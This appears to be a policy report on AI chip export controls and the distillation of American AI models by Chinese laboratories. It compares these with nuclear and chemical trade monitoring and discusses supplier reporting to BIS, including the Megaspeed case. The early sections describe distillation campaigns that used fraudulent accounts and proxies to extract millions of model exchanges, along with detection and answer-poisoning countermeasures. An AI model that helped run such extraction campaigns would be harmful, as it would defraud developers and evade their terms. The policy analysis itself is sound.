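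Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the computation that produced the skill. The student still has to learn language and general knowledge first, which takes most of the computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. But developers add such answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can noticeably change how a model reasons.

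Cost is a minor obstacle to training on another company's model outputs. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so a billion tokens would have cost $15,000. Access is a bigger obstacle for Chinese developers, because companies such as Anthropic do not offer their models in China and their terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

### What the developers and agencies allege

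In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. By October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven China-based laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

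On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly used intermediaries that resell access and disguise where requests come from. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

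Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, while DeepSeek had published the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. DeepSeek did update both models later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant the updates. They also list GPT-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone may download and build on under a permissive licence. Such errors make it harder to rely on the agencies' account of which model contributed what, though they do not refute the accusation.

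The developers' counts are more specific, but only the developers have the account records needed to check them, and they have an interest in the outcome. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation in July when it urged tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The documents that Reuters reviewed are useful because they come from the Chinese side. They show that researchers and companies openly train on answers from American models, though at a far smaller scale than Anthropic alleges.

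DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some containing AI-written text. This could explain some resemblance between the models, but not thousands of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' work with OpenAI's models.

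Chinese officials responded at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official cited by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

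### How much do the answers matter?

The US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting better engineering, algorithms and data. The number of exchanges is not enough to settle this, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them by Anthropic's February count but was then the best known of the three companies for strong models.

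Chinese companies' expectations about losing computing power provide better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If American answers were the critical input, losing rented chips would not slow Moonshot that much. The two inputs probably work together, since distilled answers are of little use to a company without the computing power to train on them. This also limits what the V3 training run shows about weaker chips. The chip-hour figure may be right, but a company without access to American models might have needed more chip-hours for the same result.

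### What the US government and Congress have done

Distillation is not illegal in itself. A customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract, and creating accounts under false names may be fraud. Theft is harder to prove. US copyright generally does not protect machine-written text without human authorship, so a developer would probably have to argue that its model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret. Some AI companies are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on books and articles without asking the authors.

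Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft (Reuters). By mid-October the government had added no company to the Entity List for this reason, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Putting a company on the Entity List would do less than Bessent's words suggest, because a listing restricts exports of items, and the government has not established that a model's answer to a question is an export. Zhipu, the Beijing company behind Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the three agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Listing the other five companies would make it harder for them to buy American chips and software, which would punish them for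 past distillation without preventing more of it. Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can prohibit services and payments as well as goods, but a company that already hides behind false accounts would presumably keep using them.

Congress has not yet passed a law on distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill against the theft of AI models. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a milder bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, help companies counter distillation. The three China measures that lawmakers agreed to attach to the defence package in December concern chips and chipmaking tools, according to The Business Times' *US Congress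 moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

For now the developers have to defend themselves. The agencies advise them to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic introduced further safeguards in October, including limits on how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Altering answers takes little effort and can spoil a training set, but the developer has to identify the right customers. A university group that sends thousands of similar questions to test a model could look much like a distiller, and if it received altered answers, it would have no way of knowing that its results were wrong.

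## How do nuclear and chemical controls watch unlisted goods?

An AI developer looking for distillers has to pick out a few dishonest customers among many honest ones who ask similar questions. Makers of pumps, valves and industrial chemicals have had the same problem for decades, because secret weapons programmes and drug laboratories buy much of what they need from ordinary suppliers. Governments cannot put every pump on a control list, so they have tried other ways to spot these buyers.

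### Suspicious enquiries after the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, secretly sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship on its way to Libya and found Malaysian-made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Libya admitted its weapons programme that December. Soon afterwards a spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, linked 20 companies on several continents to the black market, according to an AFP report in Dawn.

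IAEA inspectors mostly checked what a government declared about its own sites. Khan's network had worked between countries, sometimes without their governments' knowledge, so in November 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. Tarvainen (2009), then head of the unit, explained the reasoning in *Unfair Trade*: a country building a secret plant has to buy sensitive goods on the open market, and its attempts to buy them leave traces.

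The programme that collected these traces began in 2006 and was voluntary. A company that distrusted an enquiry would decline the sale and tell its government, which could then pass the enquiry to the IAEA in confidence, along with details of export licences it had refused. Analysts compared these reports with each other and with what they knew about smuggling networks. A single request for a vacuum pump reveals little, but if related trading companies also want high-strength steel and frequency converters, which control a centrifuge's speed, the buyer may be building an enrichment plant. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommends that governments keep watch lists of key goods to help officials notice such combinations. Customs records can't replace the enquiries because they show only the sales that went through.

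A large manufacturer can do some of this analysis itself. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes an attempt to buy vacuum pumps and repair kits from a European company, apparently for Pakistan's enrichment programme. On 14 October 2006 a trading company sent identical enquiries to the manufacturer's sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It also sent the German office a second list of goods, which a Dubai company sent to the offices in Germany and Singapore two days later. The agent in Singapore might never have known about the other requests, but the manufacturer's offices forwarded suspicious enquiries to a single database at headquarters. The export control staff there recognised the pattern, told the agents not to supply the goods and notified the authorities.

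The goods in such enquiries are often not on any control list, so the staff looked at who was asking, whether they named an end user, and how many offices they had contacted. Albright and colleagues report that smugglers sent less than 0.1% of the enquiries this manufacturer received. Suppose 10 enquiries in 10,000 are illicit, and a clerk spots all ten but also distrusts 1% of the honest ones. The clerk will flag about 110 enquiries, about 100 of them from honest customers. Repeated enquiries are better evidence, because an honest buyer rarely has a reason to send the same list to several offices of one manufacturer.

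By the end of 2007 the IAEA had invited some 20 states to take part, and several were reporting refused licences and unfilled enquiries. The IAEA does not appear to have published how many reports it received or how many companies were behind them. It has also not publicly credited the programme with finding a secret plant, so outsiders cannot tell how well the programme worked. The vacuum manufacturer's success was also limited, since the same trading companies were still looking for such goods in 2007 and 2008.

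The IAEA failed to broaden the reporting. Its secretariat had proposed that the agency's governing board ask every member state to supply such information voluntarily, but the committee that considered the proposal could not agree on any recommendations. In 2009 Tarvainen noted that the IAEA did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries, send one another.

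The IAEA still analyses trade routinely. The results affect its estimate of how quickly a country could make weapons material, and so how often inspectors visit (Ardhammar, Ayache et al., 2021, *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*). The analysts now seem to rely more on public data. *The use of trade statistics to map States’ nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Marinova, Francis et al., 2018) discusses what import and export figures can add. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* lists state declarations, industry websites and trade databases among the sources, but no enquiries from suppliers. Companies may still be sending confidential reports. If they have stopped, the loss is considerable, because trade statistics are coarse. The international customs code for vacuum pumps, for instance, does not distinguish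 a pump for a centrifuge plant from one for a food factory.

### Watch lists for drug chemicals

Illegal drug makers need precursors, the chemicals they make drugs from. A 1988 UN convention lists the main ones in two tables, and governments monitor trade in them. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an expert body, also maintains a "limited international special surveillance list" of chemicals outside the tables. Governments use this list, which creates no licence requirement, to tell chemical companies which products drug makers have been seeking, and they ask the companies to report unusual orders.

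The European Union has a similar voluntary monitoring list. EU companies must report suspicious orders for controlled precursors, but authorities only ask them to report suspicious orders for chemicals on the monitoring list. Officials also share information with one another through two online systems run by the INCB. They report seizures and diverted shipments through PICS, and they can use PEN Online Light to notify another country of a planned export of an unlisted chemical.

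Moving a chemical from the surveillance list to the UN tables requires a separate decision. A government or the INCB proposes the change. The INCB then assesses how often drug makers use the chemical, how much harm the resulting drugs do, and how much lawful industry depends on it. If the INCB recommends control, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, can approve it by a two-thirds majority. The change takes effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments. Company reports and seizures provide much of the evidence. The commission can also control a chemical that was never on the surveillance list.

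Illegal amphetamine production in Europe shows how the two kinds of list work together. Producers traditionally used BMK, a chemical the UN controls. When BMK became hard to obtain, they began importing APAAN, an unlisted chemical that they could turn into BMK. The EU put APAAN on its voluntary monitoring list, then on its control list in December 2013, and the UN commission followed in 2014. Reported seizures of APAAN in the EU fell from about 49 tonnes in 2013 to about 6 tonnes in 2014. But producers had already begun to switch to other unlisted chemicals that served the same purpose, and the UN commission added two of those to its control list in 2019 and 2020.

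The same thing happened with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The UN commission controlled two of its precursors in 2017. It added three more in March 2022, two of them close chemical relatives, as the INCB explains, and another two in 2024. The INCB reports that the commission also controlled 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs in 2024. The commission's 18 additions that year outnumbered those of the previous ten years combined.

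By 2018 the INCB was warning about "designer" precursors, which manufacturers create to get round the controls. Nvidia's H20 was a similar response to a threshold, but it was a much slower chip, whereas a drug maker can make the same drug from a designer precursor with only an extra laboratory step. In 2024 the UN commission tried to anticipate the next substitutes by controlling groups of closely related chemicals.

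Watch lists also depend on honest sellers. A company that makes a solvent for paint factories may well report a customer who has no factory. But a designer precursor has practically no lawful use, so the company that makes it usually knows that its customers make illegal drugs and will not report them. For such chemicals, the surveillance list is mainly useful to customs officers.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose

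The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, and waterworks use it every day, but using it as a weapon is still a clear breach. In 2016, a joint investigation by the UN and the convention's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), found that Syrian government forces had dropped it on towns.

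The three schedules of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, so a plant has to be much bigger before it must be declared.

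Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Inspectors can visit the larger plants. The rule is one way to watch unlisted goods without naming them. It covers these plants because one that can make pesticides on that scale might also be able to make nerve agents.

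The Novichok nerve agents show that the ban covers more than the schedules list. Soviet chemists developed them late in the Cold War, and one of the scientists disclosed the programme in the 1990s. In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on any schedule at the time, but making or keeping it as a weapon had been illegal since the convention came into force.

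The absence of Novichok agents from the schedules mattered for inspection. A laboratory that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 agents a year for research must be declared. Before the schedules changed, a laboratory could make several kilograms of a Novichok, claim it was for protective research, and remain far below the 30-tonne threshold for declaring unscheduled chemicals. In November 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

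Two months later somebody poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The OPCW found a nerve agent similar to those its members had just listed, but not covered by the new entries. Once again, the agent was unlisted but still banned. Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings. Like BIS's catch-all controls, a ban on a purpose still applies when the goods change, but it does not identify who is breaking it.

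The convention has an advantage over those controls because 193 states have agreed on which purpose to forbid, and each must make it a crime at home. Someone who wanted to make nerve agents legally would have to move to one of the very few countries that have not joined. By contrast, BIS treats making advanced chips in China as a restricted end use, but the work is legal there and a goal of government policy.

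### When companies report

Companies seem most willing and able to report under a few conditions, though nobody has tested these separately. One is that few companies make the product. *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* (Arms Control Association, 2013) recommends starting with goods that smugglers cannot easily make themselves and that only a few specialist firms produce, such as certain corrosion-resistant alloys and vacuum components. With so few firms, officials can train the staff of each one, which would hardly be possible with solvent dealers.

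Companies also have to accept that the buyer's purpose is wrong. Few manufacturers want their name connected with a secret bomb, even if the sale was legal, and large customers may drop a supplier over such a connection. These risks matter because compliance costs money. In a 2009 British survey of more than 500 exporters, 82% put the cost at 1% to 10% of revenue.

Firms must trust whoever receives their reports. They hesitate to share enquiries because they fear prosecution, even when they did not supply the goods, and because the enquiries contain commercial information. The Arms Control Association essay therefore favours a neutral third party that can remove the firm's name. Project Alpha, a British government-funded scheme at King's College London, tried this approach and worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in its first two years.

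Companies also need to be told which of their reports were useful, or they will keep flagging honest customers. A published blacklist is poor feedback because a listed trader can change names. One Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme used 13 company names, according to a US indictment. The Arms Control Association essay suggests telling companies which products smugglers want and which methods they use, since these are harder to change than a name.

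### Which conditions hold for AI inputs

AI chips meet the first condition at the factory, because a few companies design them and TSMC makes most of them. They then pass through server makers and distributors, which may receive suspicious enquiries that Nvidia never sees. High-bandwidth memory and precision optics also meet the condition, but general-purpose pumps and valves do not. Some of the vacuum companies that smugglers approached for centrifuge equipment also supply chip plants, so they already have staff who can spot a false customer.

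A shared view of the buyer's purpose is the condition that AI inputs meet least well. Almost every government officially condemns secret nuclear weapons and nerve agents, but many see nothing wrong with a Chinese company training a commercial language model. A distributor in Singapore that reports such a customer gives up revenue to enforce another country's policy, which its own government may not share. Sellers would probably be more willing to report buyers connected with weapons, but those buyers would be harder to identify.

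Companies also have reason to distrust BIS, which would receive the reports and can fine the company that sends them, whereas the IAEA had no power to punish a pump maker. No international body collects reports about AI inputs as the IAEA and the INCB do for nuclear and chemical inputs.

An operator that rents out computing power can observe a customer for months, while a pump manufacturer may receive only one email. A central office would be particularly useful for rented computing because a customer could split its rental among unconnected operators to stay below the licence limit. Each operator would know only its own contract, like the sales agent in Singapore, but officials who received notice of every contract could add them up. Since such contracts are apparently lawful, the office would need something like the drug-precursor watch lists, which ask companies to report certain kinds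 of lawful orders.

Supplier reporting works badly for training data, since much of it has no supplier who could report. It works much better for model outputs, because only a few companies run the strongest models and they can see every request. They also have their own reasons to report, since they lose business when a competitor distils their work. But each developer sees only its own accounts, and a distiller can spread its questions across several developers, as the trading company did with the vacuum manufacturer's sales offices.

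## Does voluntary reporting by industry give early warning for AI?

BIS depends on companies to notice suspicious buyers because it can examine only a small share of exports itself. One of its enforcement officials said in a speech that there were more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021. About 150 special agents investigated possible breaches in 2024, which is more than 200,000 exports per agent at the 2021 volume.

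### From an odd order to a government response

Suppose a company registered in Warsaw four months ago asks a Taiwanese server maker for 200 servers, each with eight H100 chips, and names a local data centre as the destination. If the buyer has no parent company in a restricted country, the sale needs no licence, so the server maker's own checks are the main safeguard.

The sales office passes the enquiry to the firm's compliance staff, who look for red flags. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Nvidia executives described such checks in 2025 to Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They said Nvidia looked at whether a customer had enough electricity to run the chips, where it was incorporated, who was backing it and whether it had Chinese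 owners. The Warsaw order fails the electricity check, because the servers would draw about 2 megawatts and the data centre advertises only 1. The buyer may have a good explanation, such as a second site that opens next month. If the buyer stops answering questions, the server maker should drop the sale.

A server maker that refuses an order usually has no legal duty to report it. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said in 2024 that companies must report violations in "only a couple of limited places", and refusing an order is not a violation. The buyer can then try another server maker that doesn't know about the refusal.

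A firm that reports a suspicious enquiry to BIS can make it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another seller. Officials can compare the report with licence applications, customs records and other firms' reports. If the same people have approached three manufacturers under different company names, BIS can warn other sellers by letter, inspect the data centre, add the buyer to the Entity List or help prosecutors open a case. The report gives early warning only if BIS connects it with the others and acts before another seller ships the goods.

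### Reports, lists and letters

In July 2024, BIS explained how it warns companies about risky buyers and how companies should respond. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) describes four kinds of BIS message, which the table lists alongside the reports that companies make.

| Channel | Who sends it to whom | Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
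| Suspicious-enquiry report | Seller to BIS | An order that looks like attempted diversion | Nothing; the report is voluntary |
| Tip | Anyone to BIS | Somebody else's possible breach | Nothing |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | Firm to BIS | The firm's own possible breach | Nothing, but disclosure can lower a penalty |
| No-sell list | Stays inside the firm | Customers the firm refuses to supply | Nothing |
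| Supplier-list letter | BIS to past sellers | Parties that BIS suspects of diversion | The firm must resolve any red flags |
| Project Guardian request | BIS to a firm | A buyer or product to watch for | The firm must resolve the red flag before selling; helping BIS earns credit |
| Red-flag letter | BIS to a firm | A customer that may have passed on the firm's goods illegally | The firm must resolve the doubt before selling |
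| "Is informed" letter | BIS to a firm | A named item, customer or use | The firm needs a licence |
| Required report | Firm to BIS | Facts about certain sales | The firm must file it |

A red-flag letter creates no licence requirement, but a firm that wants to keep selling to the customer has to find positive evidence that the customer has stopped diverting goods, and keep detailed records of how it reached that conclusion. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*, BIS treats shipping without resolving the doubt as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. The letter also supplies much of the knowledge that catch-all controls depend on, since the firm can hardly claim afterwards that it had no reason to suspect the customer.

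In a Project Guardian request, BIS asks a firm to watch for a particular party and to contact an agent if that party makes an enquiry. A firm that cooperates can receive a lower penalty in a later case, even an unrelated one.

In 2024 BIS was using these letters against companies that supplied electronics to Russia's military. It sent some American firms a list of about 700 foreign suppliers but did not publish the list. It recommended that companies selling any of 50 sensitive kinds of goods check their customers against a public database. The Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the UK-based Open-Source Centre, compiles that database from trade records. A seller can use it to see a buyer's dealings with other exporters, but only after the goods have shipped.

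Mandatory reports have mostly covered lawful sales, such as the monthly reports on chips for American-owned companies in Malaysia and the advance notices of some sales to China. BIS learns useful facts from these reports, but a seller can comply without reporting suspicions about anyone.

### What one report is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server maker receives 10,000 orders in a year, each from a different buyer, and 50 of the buyers intend to divert the goods. Its staff flag 60% of the diversions and 5% of the honest orders.

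correct flags = 50 × 0.60 = 30

false flags = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

share of flags that are correct = 30 ÷ 528 ≈ 6%

If the firm reported all 528 buyers to BIS, agents would spend most of their time on honest companies. Another 20 diverters would not appear in the reports.

Now suppose that all 10,000 buyers also order from a second server maker, whose staff are equally good and judge the orders independently.

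diverters flagged by both firms = 50 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 18

honest buyers flagged by both firms = 9,950 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 25

share of double flags that are correct = 18 ÷ 43 ≈ 42%

The share is seven times higher because an honest buyer rarely looks suspicious to two firms by chance. A third independent flag would raise the share to about 90%.

Even a large improvement in one firm's vetting raises the share of correct flags much less than pooling the reports of two mediocre firms. If the firm's staff caught 90% of diversions instead of 60%, about 8% of their flags would be correct. If they halved their false alarms instead, the share would be 11%, and if they did both it would be 15%. Most of the gain in useful warning therefore comes from pooling reports.

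If BIS acted only on double flags, it would miss 32 of the 50 diverters, so it would do better to use double flags to decide whom to investigate first. How much a single flag means also depends on whether the other firm examined the buyer. When both firms have examined a buyer and only one has flagged it, the buyer is a diverter about 2.5% of the time. BIS can use this distinction only if it knows which orders the firms considered harmless, and companies have little reason to volunteer that.

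The 42% also depends on the two firms judging independently. Firms that use the same checklist will tend to distrust the same honest buyers, such as young companies with no website. If the second firm flagged 30% of the honest buyers that the first had flagged, instead of 5%, only 11% of double flags would be correct. Reports are more useful when they come from firms that see different evidence. A server maker might notice a payment from an unexpected company, while the data centre named on the order might notice that no machines have arrived.

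### Megaspeed and its suppliers

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-documented case for comparison, though the investigation is unfinished and many of the claims come from unnamed officials. It bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to press reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. It is also alleged to have passed restricted chips on to China. Megaspeed denies this, and US prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December 2026.

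Some of the red flags were in public records. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In 2023 all its shares moved to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and then to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. Its total assets grew roughly 90-fold the next year, to almost $3 billion. None of this proves diversion, and a legitimate new cloud company might also have grown very quickly during the AI boom, but a careful seller would have wanted an explanation.

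The US Commerce and Justice departments published their account of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the lead in the criminal investigation. By this account, the first warning came from the government's own monitoring, although the departments did not explain what they had monitored, and a confidential tip may have contributed.

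Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its authorities later found too little evidence that the then chief executive had committed a crime.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained to senators on 3 December 2026 why the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports his testimony that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, however, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them. That apparent unwillingness was a useful warning sign that no application form would reveal. Asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its decision,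 Huang did not know the details.

Shipments to Megaspeed reportedly continued. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware that went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The two figures probably overlap. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* leaves open whether the hardware came directly from Nvidia or through other companies.

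Nvidia says that its block is voluntary and still in force, and that Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. That permission would explain repairs, but it probably wouldn't cover 17,544 chips. The New York Times showed Nvidia some of the shipping records in November 2026, and the company has not explained them. In late 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. This is consistent with a voluntary block, since a firm may refuse a customer that the law allows it to supply. If Nvidia's account is right, officials gave it little reason to be strict.

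Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so a no-sell list works only if those companies also refuse the customers on it. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through these companies, and that the count was 50,000 too low. If so, Nvidia could not fully track what server makers were selling to a customer it had blocked.

The server makers may not have known about the block, because Nvidia disclosed it publicly only in November 2026. A unit of one of them, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, was among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, according to shipping records reviewed by Reuters and cited in Head Topics' *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Servers Found in Shanghai to Malaysian Customer*. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 restricted chips was in a Shanghai data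 centre.

Gigabyte took three days to trace the serial numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte would not identify the customer or say whether Megaspeed was one of its customers, and said no US officials had contacted it. If the Malaysian buyer was connected to Megaspeed, which nobody has shown, Gigabyte needed to know about Nvidia's June 2025 doubts before it shipped.

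But the suspicion was public by October 2025. A New York Times investigation that month reported allegations that Megaspeed had sent chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies (relayed in Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). On 13 October Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the company (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Any server maker that followed the news had a red flag before the reported imports of November. In December Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of illicit exports. It has since hired an American law firm to carry out what it called, according to AP, a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

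BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's block. They now need a licence for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing erroneous and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

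Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the trade blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the case. Commerce maintains that it acted "strictly by the book", as quoted in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

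Investigators sometimes have a good reason to delay a listing, because it tells the suspect that they are interested. That reason had largely gone by June 2025, when agents interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. BIS also did not have to wait for proof, since it based its eventual listing on risk alone. BIS had its first warning in 2024 and Nvidia had its own doubts by mid-2025, so the government's response seems to have been the slowest step, and more reports from industry would not obviously have sped it up.

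### What a company gains and loses by reporting

A seller that refuses and reports a buyer loses the order, and a competitor may take it. If every seller reported its suspicions, none would fall behind the others, but each is better off if only its competitors report. So a seller has one reason to keep quiet even when it has no sympathy for the buyer. Sellers could warn one another directly, but agreeing to refuse a customer might get them in trouble under antitrust law. Reporting their suspicions to BIS is safer.

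Companies that earn a lot from borderline customers also have little reason to look closely. The New York Times reported that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance. Nvidia says it takes allegations of smuggling seriously. After the newspaper asked about its oversight, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for national security. Its board has also formed a committee on export controls.

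If a firm reports a buyer and later sells to that buyer, the report can be used against the firm as evidence that it had doubts. This gives a cautious compliance officer a reason to refuse the order without reporting it and to put as little as possible in writing.

Voluntary self-disclosure is riskier for a firm because it is reporting its own breach. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, the starting penalty for a serious case is at most the legal maximum, usually twice the value of the sale, and disclosure halves that cap. In another invented example, a firm discovers that it illegally shipped $10 million worth of servers. Its starting penalty is at most $10 million if it discloses, and up to $20 million if it says nothing and BIS finds out. On these figures alone, the expected penalty is lower if the firm stays silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

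To encourage firms to disclose violations, BIS began in 2023 to treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and to invite tips about competitors. Some lawyers think the changes have discouraged disclosure instead. Marwa Hassoun of the electronics manufacturer TE Connectivity described industry discussion of a "chilling effect" on disclosures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Officials Discuss High-Risk Exports, Voluntary Disclosure Calculus*. Lawyers have also complained that they cannot tell which violations BIS will regard as minor. A firm that expects a warning letter may get a public penalty.

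Wolf argues that a violation involving Russia or China seldom stays secret, because a competitor or a reporter will probably find out. The Commerce and Justice Departments count 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling under the Trump administration, which shows that some breaches come to light. Nobody knows how many stay hidden, so a firm has to guess how likely it is to be caught.

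Companies that disclose their own violations can still face large penalties. The German company Bosch supplied Huawei with small sensors, of a kind common in phones and cars, without the required licence. Bosch disclosed the violations itself and cooperated with the investigation, yet it agreed to pay $36,184,680, according to BIS. The penalty might have been much larger without the disclosure, but companies that see only the amount may be discouraged from reporting their own violations.

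BIS invites confidential reports and self-disclosures on its *Enforcement* page but gives no figures there for either. The number of disclosures alone would not show whether there is a chilling effect, since a fall could mean that firms were breaking the rules less often. It would be more useful to know how many suspicious-enquiry reports BIS receives about AI chips, how many concern the same buyer, and how long the agency takes to act on them.

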